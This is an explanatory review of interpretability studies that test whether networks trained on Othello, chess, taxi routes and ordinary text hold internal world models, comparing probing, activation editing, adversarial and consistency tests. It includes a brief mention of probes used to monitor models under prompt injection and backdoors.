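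Othello has a milder version of the same problem. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6 whether Black opens at D6 or C5, so a network that confused the two openings would still predict a legal reply. The legal moves differ one move later. If White plays C6, Black can then play C5 only if the game opened at D6, and D6 only if it opened at C5.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that if two states differ in a way that matters to the rules, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other. In the tall Connect Four game, the shortest such continuation can be hundreds of moves long, so checking only the next move would miss that a model confuses the two states.

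### Comparing continuations

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The compression test uses pairs of move lists that lead to the same state. For example, "D6, C6, C5" and "C5, C6, D6" produce the same Othello board, on which White can play only C4 or E6. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one list, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%. The pair passes only if every one of those moves also gets more than 1% after the other list.

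The distinction test uses lists that lead to different states, such as "D6" and "C5". The continuation "C6, C5" is legal after the first and illegal after the second. Recall is the share of such continuations that the network accepts after the list where they are legal and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the distinctions the network makes that match the rules. A network that accepted every continuation would pass the compression test perfectly but have a recall of zero.

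Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to transformers of their own, trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route lists an origin and a destination, followed by a compass direction for every turn. The hidden state is the destination and the current intersection, which is one of 4,580. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest after random traffic delays, and a third from 91 million random walks.

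| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The Othello-GPT trained on random games passes the test, which fits the evidence from probes and edits. The championship network fails, but it also chose illegal moves far more often than the other network, and probes decoded its board less accurately. Because it was not near-perfect on either measure, its failure does not support Cao and colleagues' interpretation that near-perfect legality and decoding can coexist with memorised statistics.

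The taxi networks are a better example of the clash. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91%, 92% and 99% accuracy, in the order of the table. The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared longer continuations.

#### The effect of the 1% cut-off

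The championship network's score of zero probably exaggerates its incoherence. In random games, every legal move is equally likely, so a 1% cut-off separates legal moves from illegal ones well. Strong players avoid many legal moves, and the order of their moves may reveal something about how they play. A good predictor of their games could therefore give a weak but legal move 1.2% after one list of moves and 0.8% after another that leads to the same board. It would then fail the test even if its internal board were perfect. The test boards also came from random games, which differ from the championship games the network was trained on.

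The taxi scores depend on the cut-off too. These are the results for the random-walk network in a smaller set of tests:

| Cut-off | Compression | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No cut-off gives a high score on both measures, although 0.01% comes fairly close. The remaining failures are harder to excuse than with human Othello games. Turns in the training walks were picked at random from the available streets, so the training data gave little basis for assigning a legal turn a tiny probability.

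Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their method added a false street only when the real streets could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one. Occasional slips on an otherwise accurate map therefore do not fully explain the network's mistakes.

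#### Detours

Another of their tests uses detours and needs no cut-off. While the network generates a route or a game, the researchers sometimes replace its choice with the legal option it ranks lowest. They then let it continue and check whether the complete sequence is valid. The table gives the percentage of valid sequences for different probabilities of a detour at each step.

| Network | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
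| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of these routes would contain at least one detour. That is close to the share of routes that failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

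When no detours were imposed, the championship network completed every game legally, even though it often predicts illegal moves in games played by others. Presumably the moves it ranks highest lead to positions like those in its training data.

Incoherence does not always make a network fragile. The random-walk network failed the compression test on half of the states but still finished 93% of its routes when half of its turns could be replaced. Its distinction scores predicted this robustness much better than its compression score did.

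Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in chat models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. This gave it a compression score of 0.21.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network could also hold a state that it uses only for the task it learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by training networks further on small new tasks and examining how they generalised. The paper calls this test an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations. Inductive bias is a network's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the examples.

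For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and then tested it on other lists. If the network generalised from the board, it should give the same answer for lists that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

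| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier training | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer treat identical boards more consistently, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, even though its top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

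Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network groups boards by their legal moves. If so, it would tend to treat the openings D6 and C5 alike, because both leave White with C4, C6 and E6. The separation score was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. When they trained networks to output the board, the incorrect boards often still had the correct legal moves. They connect this with the "bag of heuristics" account of Othello-GPT.

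The grouping could also arise because boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in general. The comparison doesn't hold the number of differing discs constant, and even a network that represents the board perfectly could treat similar boards similarly.

Random labels are a strange task for such a network as well. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, so knowing the contents of one board doesn't help with the other. Representing 64 squares separately is useful for learning rules about the squares, and the same study includes three tasks of that kind:

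| What the network had to predict | No earlier training | Trained on Othello moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves clearly helped here. The network must have carried over information about disc colours, which a record of the legal moves alone would not supply. The random-label results therefore show that the network doesn't represent each board as a single indivisible state, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't represent the board at all.

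#### Orbits without gravity

The best-known result of the 2025 study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted future positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned something like Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on both masses and the distance between them:

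F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

They trained the model further to predict forces, using a small share of the true values, and the predicted forces were poor. They also used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the model's predictions for five groups of solar systems. This produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One depended only on a mass, not on distance. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered the correct law every time.

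The comparison isn't quite fair. The simulated planets were too light to affect the orbits, so the coordinates contain no information about a planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit, so that it could in principle infer the effect of the fixed masses. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits reveal more about those masses, but neither change led to Newton's law.

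The result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning a reusable law of motion. It is weaker evidence about whether the network represents the planets' current state. Kepler described orbits accurately without a law of force, and a network could do something similar.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Tests on ordinary games measure how often a network makes errors, but not whether legal play can lead it into one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built opponents that use legal moves to try to cause errors. They trained 24 12-layer chess networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, and the others came from strong players, chess programs and the website Lichess.

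The usual method trains the network to predict the next token. A second method trains it to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two methods each combine one of these with a linear board probe that is trained together with the network.

Each attack starts from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training games. The opponent plays White and may make only legal moves. The strongest attack chooses the legal move after which the network assigns the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The network answers with its top-ranked move. The attack succeeds if the network ever makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended.

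The table shows how often different opponents succeeded against networks trained only to predict the next token.

| Training games | Legal moves on test games | Random opponent | Attack on the probe's board | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 77.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 54.1% | 97.2% |
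| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | about 6% | about 39% |

Across all four training methods, the strongest attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs against networks trained on random games. On test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. If illegal moves occurred independently 0.14% of the time, about 7% of 50-move series would contain at least one. The attack succeeds far more often because it steers the game towards positions where the network is more likely to make an illegal move.

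Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether a network tracks the board. The strongest attack on the network trained on 10 million random games forced an illegal move in 44.5% of runs and a false end of the game in 50.2%. Many networks also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. That limit doesn't explain most of the 97.2%, though, because those runs averaged only about 52 moves after the opening.

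The Lichess network seems much harder to attack, but its resistance depends on familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 20, 40 or 60 random moves instead of an opening from its training games, the strongest attack succeeded in 67%, 79% and 86% of runs. They suggest that the network normally avoids failure because it predicts good moves, which lead to positions like those in its training games.

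Balogh and Jelasity also tried the detour method, in which the opponent plays the move that the network considers least likely. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this succeeded in only 51.6% of runs, less often than random play did. Othello-GPT's near-perfect detour scores could therefore miss errors that a stronger opponent would find, though Balogh and Jelasity tested only chess.

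### Does the decoded board control the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board found by probes has no causal role in most of their networks. In one test, the network's opponent chose the move that most increased the probe's error. This opponent made the probes less accurate but caused fewer illegal predictions than a random opponent did.

Training the network together with a board probe didn't help either. For the network trained on 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of runs.

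Both results concern the last layer, where all of their probes read the activations and only the final scoring step remains. Hazineh and colleagues, and separately Karvonen, edited the board representation one layer at a time and found that the edits worked in the middle layers but had almost no effect at the last one. A network can therefore use the board representation in earlier layers but not in the last. Training a probe on the last layer may only reward the network for keeping the board easy to read there, even though nothing uses it.

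#### What the gradients can show

Balogh and Jelasity's other argument compares two gradients at the last layer:

g(move) = ∂L(move)/∂x

g(board) = ∂L(board)/∂x

Here x is the activation, L(move) is the loss for the next token, and L(board) is the probe's loss. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to x would raise the corresponding loss fastest. The average cosine distance between the two gradients was 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the activation.

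An average cosine distance near 1 doesn't show that the gradients were unrelated, even at the last layer, because positive and negative similarities can cancel. If the cosine similarity were 0.8 at one position and −0.8 at another, the average distance would be exactly 1, although the gradients were strongly related at both positions.

Some cancellation is almost unavoidable in networks trained to predict the next token in random games, because the move gradient, unlike the board gradient, depends on which legal move came next. If a network already gives every option the right probability, its move gradient averages to zero over the possible continuations. The two gradients would then look nearly unrelated on average whether or not the network uses the board.

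#### Are the mistakes consistent with the board?

Balogh and Jelasity ran a more informative check, similar to the one suggested earlier for Othello-GPT's mistakes. They tested whether the illegal moves forced by the attack on the probe would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For networks trained on the three largest collections, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been, so the decoded board was usually good enough to rule out the move the network made.

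This counts against the simplest explanation, that the network uses a wrong board, the probe recovers that same board, and the illegal move follows from it. But a network can also have the right board and misapply the rules. For example, it could have every chess piece on the correct square and still choose a move that illegally exposes the king to a distant bishop. Common mistakes included choosing a piece that could not move, and the networks trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves. Balogh and Jelasity acknowledge that only some errors, such as trying to move a piece from an empty square, clearly indicate a wrong board.

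### Why the edits and the attacks disagree

The successful board edits and Balogh and Jelasity's experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Successful edits in Othello and chess | Balogh and Jelasity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | Middle layers or many layers | Last layer |
| Labels for the discs or pieces | Mostly "mine" and "yours" | White and black |
| What the researchers change | The activations | The moves that the network receives |
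| Positions | Mostly ordinary games, with some impossible boards | Positions chosen by an opponent |
| Measure | Whether the next predictions fit the edited board | Whether the network errs at any point in a game |

Training data doesn't fully explain the differences in results. Training on random games gave the best results in Othello but some of the worst against the strongest chess attack. Karvonen's edits worked on chess networks trained on the same Lichess collection that Balogh and Jelasity used. The choice of layer and labels better explains the difference between those two studies, although the networks also split moves into tokens differently.

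The layer to test may vary between networks. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained with reinforcement learning on board tasks, using 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. Copying the activation at the answer position from the first board's run into the second's changed the prediction to the first board's best move in 66 pairs at layer 25 of 28. The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21, where the network could still read the original board from other positions. Layer 25 is so close to the output that its activation may already contain the chosen move instead of the board.

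The conclusion also depends on how errors are measured. Othello-GPT still predicted an occasional illegal move after Li and colleagues successfully edited its board representation, so it would fail a test in which an opponent needs to find only one mistake. A network can use its board representation throughout a game and still misapply the rules in some positions.

Balogh and Jelasity could test their conclusion more directly by applying Karvonen's edits to the middle layers of their own networks. If editing the board representation there changed the moves as the rules require, the representation would have a causal role despite the successful attacks. The same experiment is needed on the taxi networks, because Vafa and colleagues decoded the current intersection only from the last layer and never edited its representation. Their high probe accuracy therefore does not show whether the networks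 use that information to choose a turn.

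## World models in language models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can edit a chess network's internal representation of the board and score its next move because they know the true position and every legal reply. No program can compute the state of the world after each sentence of a novel, so for models trained on ordinary text, researchers pick a few facts, such as where a city lies or which box holds an apple, and test whether the model represents them.

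Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, treat probing as a test of whether a model represents the hidden variables of the process that generated its training text. They can draw strong conclusions from a probe because they study a grid world where they know that process exactly, but nobody has an exact description of the process behind web pages and books.

Labels are also less certain than in a game, because a story may never make clear whether a closed chest contains a key, and several towns may share a name. Text can also state the answer outright, as in "the apple is in the box", whereas a list of Othello moves never gives the colour of D4. Recovering such a stated fact with a probe only shows that the network kept a record of what it read. The errors that an edit adds or removes are harder to count too, because thousands of different words could acceptably follow an English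 sentence, while the rules of Othello give every legal continuation.

"The world" here can mean either the situation that the current text describes, which is the closest equivalent of an Othello board, or lasting facts that the network learned in training, such as the location of Paris.

### Beakers and text adventures

A year before Othello-GPT, Li, Nye and Andreas tested for the first kind of world in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They took BART and T5, which had already been trained on large collections of ordinary text, and trained them further on two simple domains, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text starts with the contents of every beaker in a row, followed by instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

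Each model has an encoder, which turns the text so far into activations, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. The encoder's activations at each word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, so the activations at the words that describe a beaker at the start of a text can encode the beaker's state at the end.

The probe averaged the activations over the words for one entity and used a linear classifier to label each statement about that entity true or false. In TextWorld, "unknown" was a third possible label. The table gives the percentage of entities (or pairs of entities) and the percentage of texts for which every label was correct.

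| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, trained on ordinary text and the domain | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, trained on ordinary text only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained on the domain only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
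| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Guessing that nothing has changed is a useful baseline, because the text states the initial contents outright. This guess is right for 62.7% of beakers, so the other 37.3% changed. The T5 probe's accuracy is 12.8 points higher, so even if it got every unchanged beaker right, it must also have got at least a third of the changed ones right. This is evidence that the network computes updates, but the probe is far less accurate than those that read near-perfect boards from Othello-GPT. Most of the ability came from ordinary text, since T5 did almost as well on single beakers without any training on Alchemy.

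To test whether the models use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas patched activations between two texts. Both texts began with the same beakers, but the first beaker was emptied in the first text and the second beaker in the second. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the activations for the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. If the activations store the state of each beaker, the decoder should treat both as empty and write no instruction that needs liquid from either.

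| Activations given to the decoder | BART, fits both beakers being empty | T5, fits both beakers being empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the text that empties the first beaker | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| From the text that empties the second beaker | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 57.7% | 75.4% |

Without patching, the models wrote instructions that fitted the one emptied beaker 87% to 96% of the time. Against that baseline, the mixture worked well for T5 and less well for BART. But the patch copied everything the network had stored at those words, not only what the probe decodes. In every text, the emptied beaker was also the one the last instruction mentioned. A patch from a text in which the beaker is only half drained would help distinguish "this beaker is empty" from "someone has just used this beaker".

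Li, Nye and Andreas say that their experiments leave open whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in its internal state. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) added descriptions of the true state to the Alchemy training text, which significantly improved the model's predictions of both the state and the text. Evidently, a model trained on the instructions alone tracks the beakers less accurately than it could.

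### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of lasting facts in the Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and news events and saved the activation at each name's last token. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest.

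The results below are for the largest model. R² is again the share of variation explained. The last two columns show the share of other items that the probe places closer to an item's true position than it places the item itself. A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

| Names | R², linear probe | R², two-layer probe | Error, random split | Error, whole block held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
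| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The two-layer probe did hardly better than the linear one, so a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover the information. Larger models gave better maps, and accuracy rose through the first half of the layers before levelling off. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the probes noticeably less accurate, but asking the model for the location made almost no difference.

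#### A map, or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection to these maps themselves. Suppose the network has a separate direction for each country and no coordinates at all. A linear probe could still produce a map:

latitude = (latitude of France) × (is in France) + (latitude of Peru) × (is in Peru) + …

If a network encoded only the country each town belongs to, a probe trained to predict coordinates would place every French town at the centre of France. The location of France would come from the researcher's labels, not from the network.

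Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes were only adding up labels such as country by leaving whole blocks out of the training data, such as one country, one US state or one century. A probe that adds up country labels can't learn a latitude for a country it has never seen. The error for unseen countries more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed well below chance. For New York City the held-out error was 0.433, close to chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, because broader labels could produce the same pattern. If the network represented "South America", for example, a probe could place Peru roughly right without having seen it.

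About a quarter of the place names in the world data included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the word "Iowa". But attention can still carry information from "Iowa" forward to the last token. An accurate prediction for such a name therefore shows that the network represents the location of the state or province, but not necessarily that of the place within it.

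Earlier researchers had also recovered rough coordinates from word co-occurrence alone, though only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. A sceptic who thinks language models store surface statistics would therefore also expect some kind of map. Finding one doesn't distinguish that view from the world-model view unless the network also uses the map to make inferences.

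#### How far the causal tests went

To test whether the model uses the information the probe finds, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's directions. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts such as "*It* by Stephen King was written in 19", fixed this neuron at different values, and measured the probabilities of the next digit. Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade in all three examples they show, which are a song, a film and a book. They compared this neuron with nine others from the same layer.

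They also switched off four neurons, one at a time, and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most for each. Without one "space neuron", the model did worse at naming climate types and at finishing phrases about average temperatures. Without one "time neuron", it did worse at predicting titles, mostly of albums, in passages about pop music from the early 1990s. That neuron might equally represent the period or its pop music. Because the passages were selected for the largest effects, they also can't show how much a neuron matters on average.

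Gurnee and Tegmark go beyond what their tests support when they describe the neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses these features. Three prompts show that one neuron can influence a date, but they did not move a city's representation along the probe's direction and check whether the model then gave the city new neighbours, a new climate and a new time zone. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they "conjecture, but do not show" that the maps belong to a causal world model.

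*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), which reused the same data and the smallest Llama 2 model, gives another reason to be careful with such an edit. It searched for smooth functions of the date that a weighted sum of the activation values can predict, rather than probing only for the date itself, and found several. Dates would then lie along a curve through several dimensions of the activation space, and the linear probe would capture only the curve's projection onto a single line. Pushing an activation far along that line could take it off the curve, to where no real date lies.

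### Which fact belongs to whom

A map has one location per place, but a model reading a story has to keep track of which facts belong to which person. Researchers call this binding. After reading "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", for example, a model could represent both names and both countries without representing who lives where.

Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that an activation can hold two parts added together, one for the word and one for the binding:

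Alice = f(Alice) + b₁    Laos = g(Laos) + c₁

Bob = f(Bob) + b₂    Peru = g(Peru) + c₂

Here b₁ and c₁ mark Alice and Laos as the first pair, and b₂ and c₂ mark Bob and Peru as the second. Adding b₂ − b₁ to Alice's activation and b₁ − b₂ to Bob's makes the model answer that Alice lives in Peru. The words in the prompt stay the same, so the edit changes only which person the model pairs with which country.

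To decode such pairs from new texts, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, needed a test of whether two activations belong together. They looked for a matrix H that gives a high score only to matching pairs:

score = b H c

Training H on labelled pairs would tie it to the binding vectors in the training texts. They instead derived H from the model's own answers, in four steps:

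1. Estimate b₂ − b₁ and c₂ − c₁ by averaging over many texts.
2. Move both names to the midpoint between b₁ and b₂, and both countries to the midpoint between c₁ and c₂. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5.
3. Add a small vector x to Alice and subtract it from Bob. Add a small vector y to Laos and subtract it from Peru.
4. Measure how far the average probability of the right country, F(x, y), rises above 0.5.

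If x and y match in the way the model uses for binding, the model answers correctly again. For small changes, F is roughly 0.5 plus a multiple of x H y, so its second derivative with respect to x and y gives H up to a constant, without the need to test every pair of directions.

The complete method, called a propositional probe, first uses linear probes at layer 20 of 40 to find the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text. It then uses the binding score to attach each country, job and food to the name it matches best. The output is a list of statements such as "Carol lives in Italy".

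Feng and colleagues used probes to decode lists of statements from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They built the probes from template sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They scored each decoded list by dividing the number of correct statements by the number of statements in either the true list or the decoded one. If a text contains six facts and the probes find five of them plus one false one, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. On the stories and translations, the probes' score was within 10% of the score from asking the model directly.

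The method clearly improves on separate probes because H comes from an intervention. Feng and colleagues also report that the directions it picks out causally control the binding. But the passages state every fact outright and describe situations that don't change. So the probes recover an organised record of the text, which would be only the starting point for tracking a situation.

#### When the answer contradicts the text

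The same probes can be used when a model answers wrongly. Feng and colleagues tested them in three settings: prompt injections, which are planted instructions that mislead the model; backdoors, which are unwanted behaviors that someone trains into it; and gender bias, where the model may answer that Greg is the physicist and Laura the nurse when the reverse is true in the text. In all three, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. They suggest that language models often represent their input correctly but fail to use that representation.

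Part of this result may follow from the model's architecture. In Tulu-2-13b, as in Othello-GPT, an activation can't depend on later input, so an instruction placed after a passage can't affect what a probe reads from the passage. The same would be true of an ordinary program that extracted facts from the text. The faithful statements read from the passage show that the right information was still available to later layers, even though it didn't determine the model's wrong answer. To test whether it had any influence, researchers could swap the binding of Greg and Laura while the model is answering wrongly. If the answer stayed the same, it wouldn't depend on the model's record of who does which job.

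### Retrieving facts by their position

Several studies of binding have found that networks tag items by the order in which they appear. Prakash and colleagues (2025) used causal abstraction to study how a language model tracks what the characters in a story believe. This is harder than tracking a board, because two characters can believe different things about the same object, and a single record of the true state isn't enough to answer questions about both. Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a "lookback", in which the network finds the tag needed for a question, then uses it to retrieve the word with that tag.

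A swap between two texts can show whether a network passes on a tag or the word itself. Take these two simplified examples:

- Base: The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1. Box 1 contains the
- Source: The jade is in Box 1, the map is in Box 0. Box 1 contains the

In the base text the answer is "peach", the second object. In the source text it is "jade", the first object. Suppose researchers copy an activation from the last word of the source run into the base run. If the activation contains the answer itself, the model should predict "jade". If it contains only the answer's position, the model should predict "apple", which is the first object in the base text and the wrong answer to both questions.

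Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, ran swaps of this kind on CodeLlama-13B, and patches in the middle layers gave the answer for a position. This is good evidence that the network uses the tags, because an unspecific disturbance would be unlikely to produce the one word that the hypothesis predicts. They also used path patching to identify four groups of attention heads that carry the tag:

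1. In early layers, heads at the earlier mention of the box number collect the position of its object.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the question look back to the earlier mention and copy this position.
3. Heads at the last word copy it from the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the last word find the object in that position and raise its logit.

The tags may not always be this simple. Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the tags combined at least three binding mechanisms, in proportions that varied with the context.

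### Boxes whose contents change

Othello is hard to track because each move changes the board, and most studies of binding don't include such changes. Tang and colleagues include them in a benchmark of seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of every box, then gives instructions to put objects in, remove them or move them, and ends with an unfinished sentence of the form "Box 1 contains the".

A network could update a record of all the boxes as it reads, or collect what it needs only after reading the question. To distinguish these, the researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the last word before the answer. One set had to predict where each object was, out of eight options (the seven boxes or none). The other had to predict whether each object was in the box named in the question.

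| What the probe had to decode in CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy on objects in the text | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which box holds each object | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Whether each object is in the box in question | Almost 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't keep a running record of the boxes. The low score alone would be weak support for this, because the labels were box numbers, while the network appears to store positions. A similar mismatch made the first linear probes fail on Othello-GPT. The network also doesn't need to store, at the last word, the contents of boxes that the question doesn't mention. But the researchers also couldn't decode a box's updated contents at the instruction that changed it.

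Next they checked whether the network works through the instructions one layer at a time once it has the question. Probes could decode the box's old and new contents at around the same layers, which suggests that the network collects all the relevant objects in parallel. Step-by-step processing should have made the earlier contents decodable in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. The networks that learned to track permutations, by contrast, combined actions over successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the text. Their instructions name every object they affect, so a network can often find the answer by looking up the right words, whereas a list of Othello moves does not name the discs that each move flips.

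This shortcut causes errors when an object is removed from a box. Tang and colleagues report that the network marks the removed object with a tag that suppresses it everywhere, not just in the box it came from. If someone takes an apple out of Box 0 while another apple is in Box 1, a tag on "apple" would make the network less likely to list the apple in Box 1, even though it is still there. They used this mechanism to predict several kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and then found them in the model's answers. A network that read its answers from one consistent record of the boxes wouldn't make these mistakes. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

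### A nine-square board described in words

Board games can also be used to test models trained on ordinary text, because the true state of the board is known. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* trained small language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families on tic-tac-toe by rewarding legal or optimal moves. Its best model's rate of optimal moves rose from 8.0% to 75.6%. The prompt describes every square, so the model never has to work out the board from a list of moves.

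This training added almost no information that linear probes could detect. Probes at the middle layer perfectly predicted whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, both before and after training. For the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block a threat, the AUROC was 0.686 before training and 0.684 after. The study also trained probes on shuffled labels 999 times per property, and none scored above 0.61, so the probes trained on the true labels weren't simply memorising. The study did not probe the contents of individual squares, so it provides little evidence about an internal board in the sense used for Othello-GPT.

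The study's sparse autoencoders seem to show more change. In a two-dimensional plot of the features at layer 12, whose turn it was became much less prominent and the stage of the game became much more prominent. A simpler check on the raw activations confirms only the first change. Along the main axis, the share of variation explained by the turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, but the share explained by the stage of the game stayed near 0.20. The apparent rise in the prominence of the game's stage may come from how the plot was made.

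The paper sets out a procedure for patching individual SAE features, but the patching results it reports come from copying whole activations. Copying them at layer 25 switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. By comparison, the model chose that move in 10 pairs without a patch, and patches from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12. In a separate test at six layers, pushing activations along the side-to-move direction never made the model play for the other side. So although probes decode the side to move perfectly, this property doesn't control the move, at least along this direction.

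The model was also less accurate when the same boards were drawn as grids of text characters (50.3%) than when they were described in words (75.6%). The researchers also rotated or reflected boards that have a single best move. A perfect player would always choose the matching square, but the model did so for only about 60% of pairs. Ordinary mistakes lower that figure too, so it doesn't measure inconsistency alone. The change of format is easier to interpret because the board and the right answer stay the same.

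### How the evidence compares with Othello-GPT

The table sets the main studies against the three questions.

| Study | Decodable? | Used? | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Nye and Andreas | Partly, including some changes | Yes, for whole descriptions of beakers | Not tested |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Yes, though perhaps as regions | A few single neurons | Not tested |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, for facts stated in the text | Yes, for binding | Answers can contradict the decoded facts |
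| Tang and colleagues | Only for the box in question | Yes, for position tags | No, at least after removals |
| *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* | Turn and stage of the game; squares not tested | Whole activations near the output | No, answers depend on the format |

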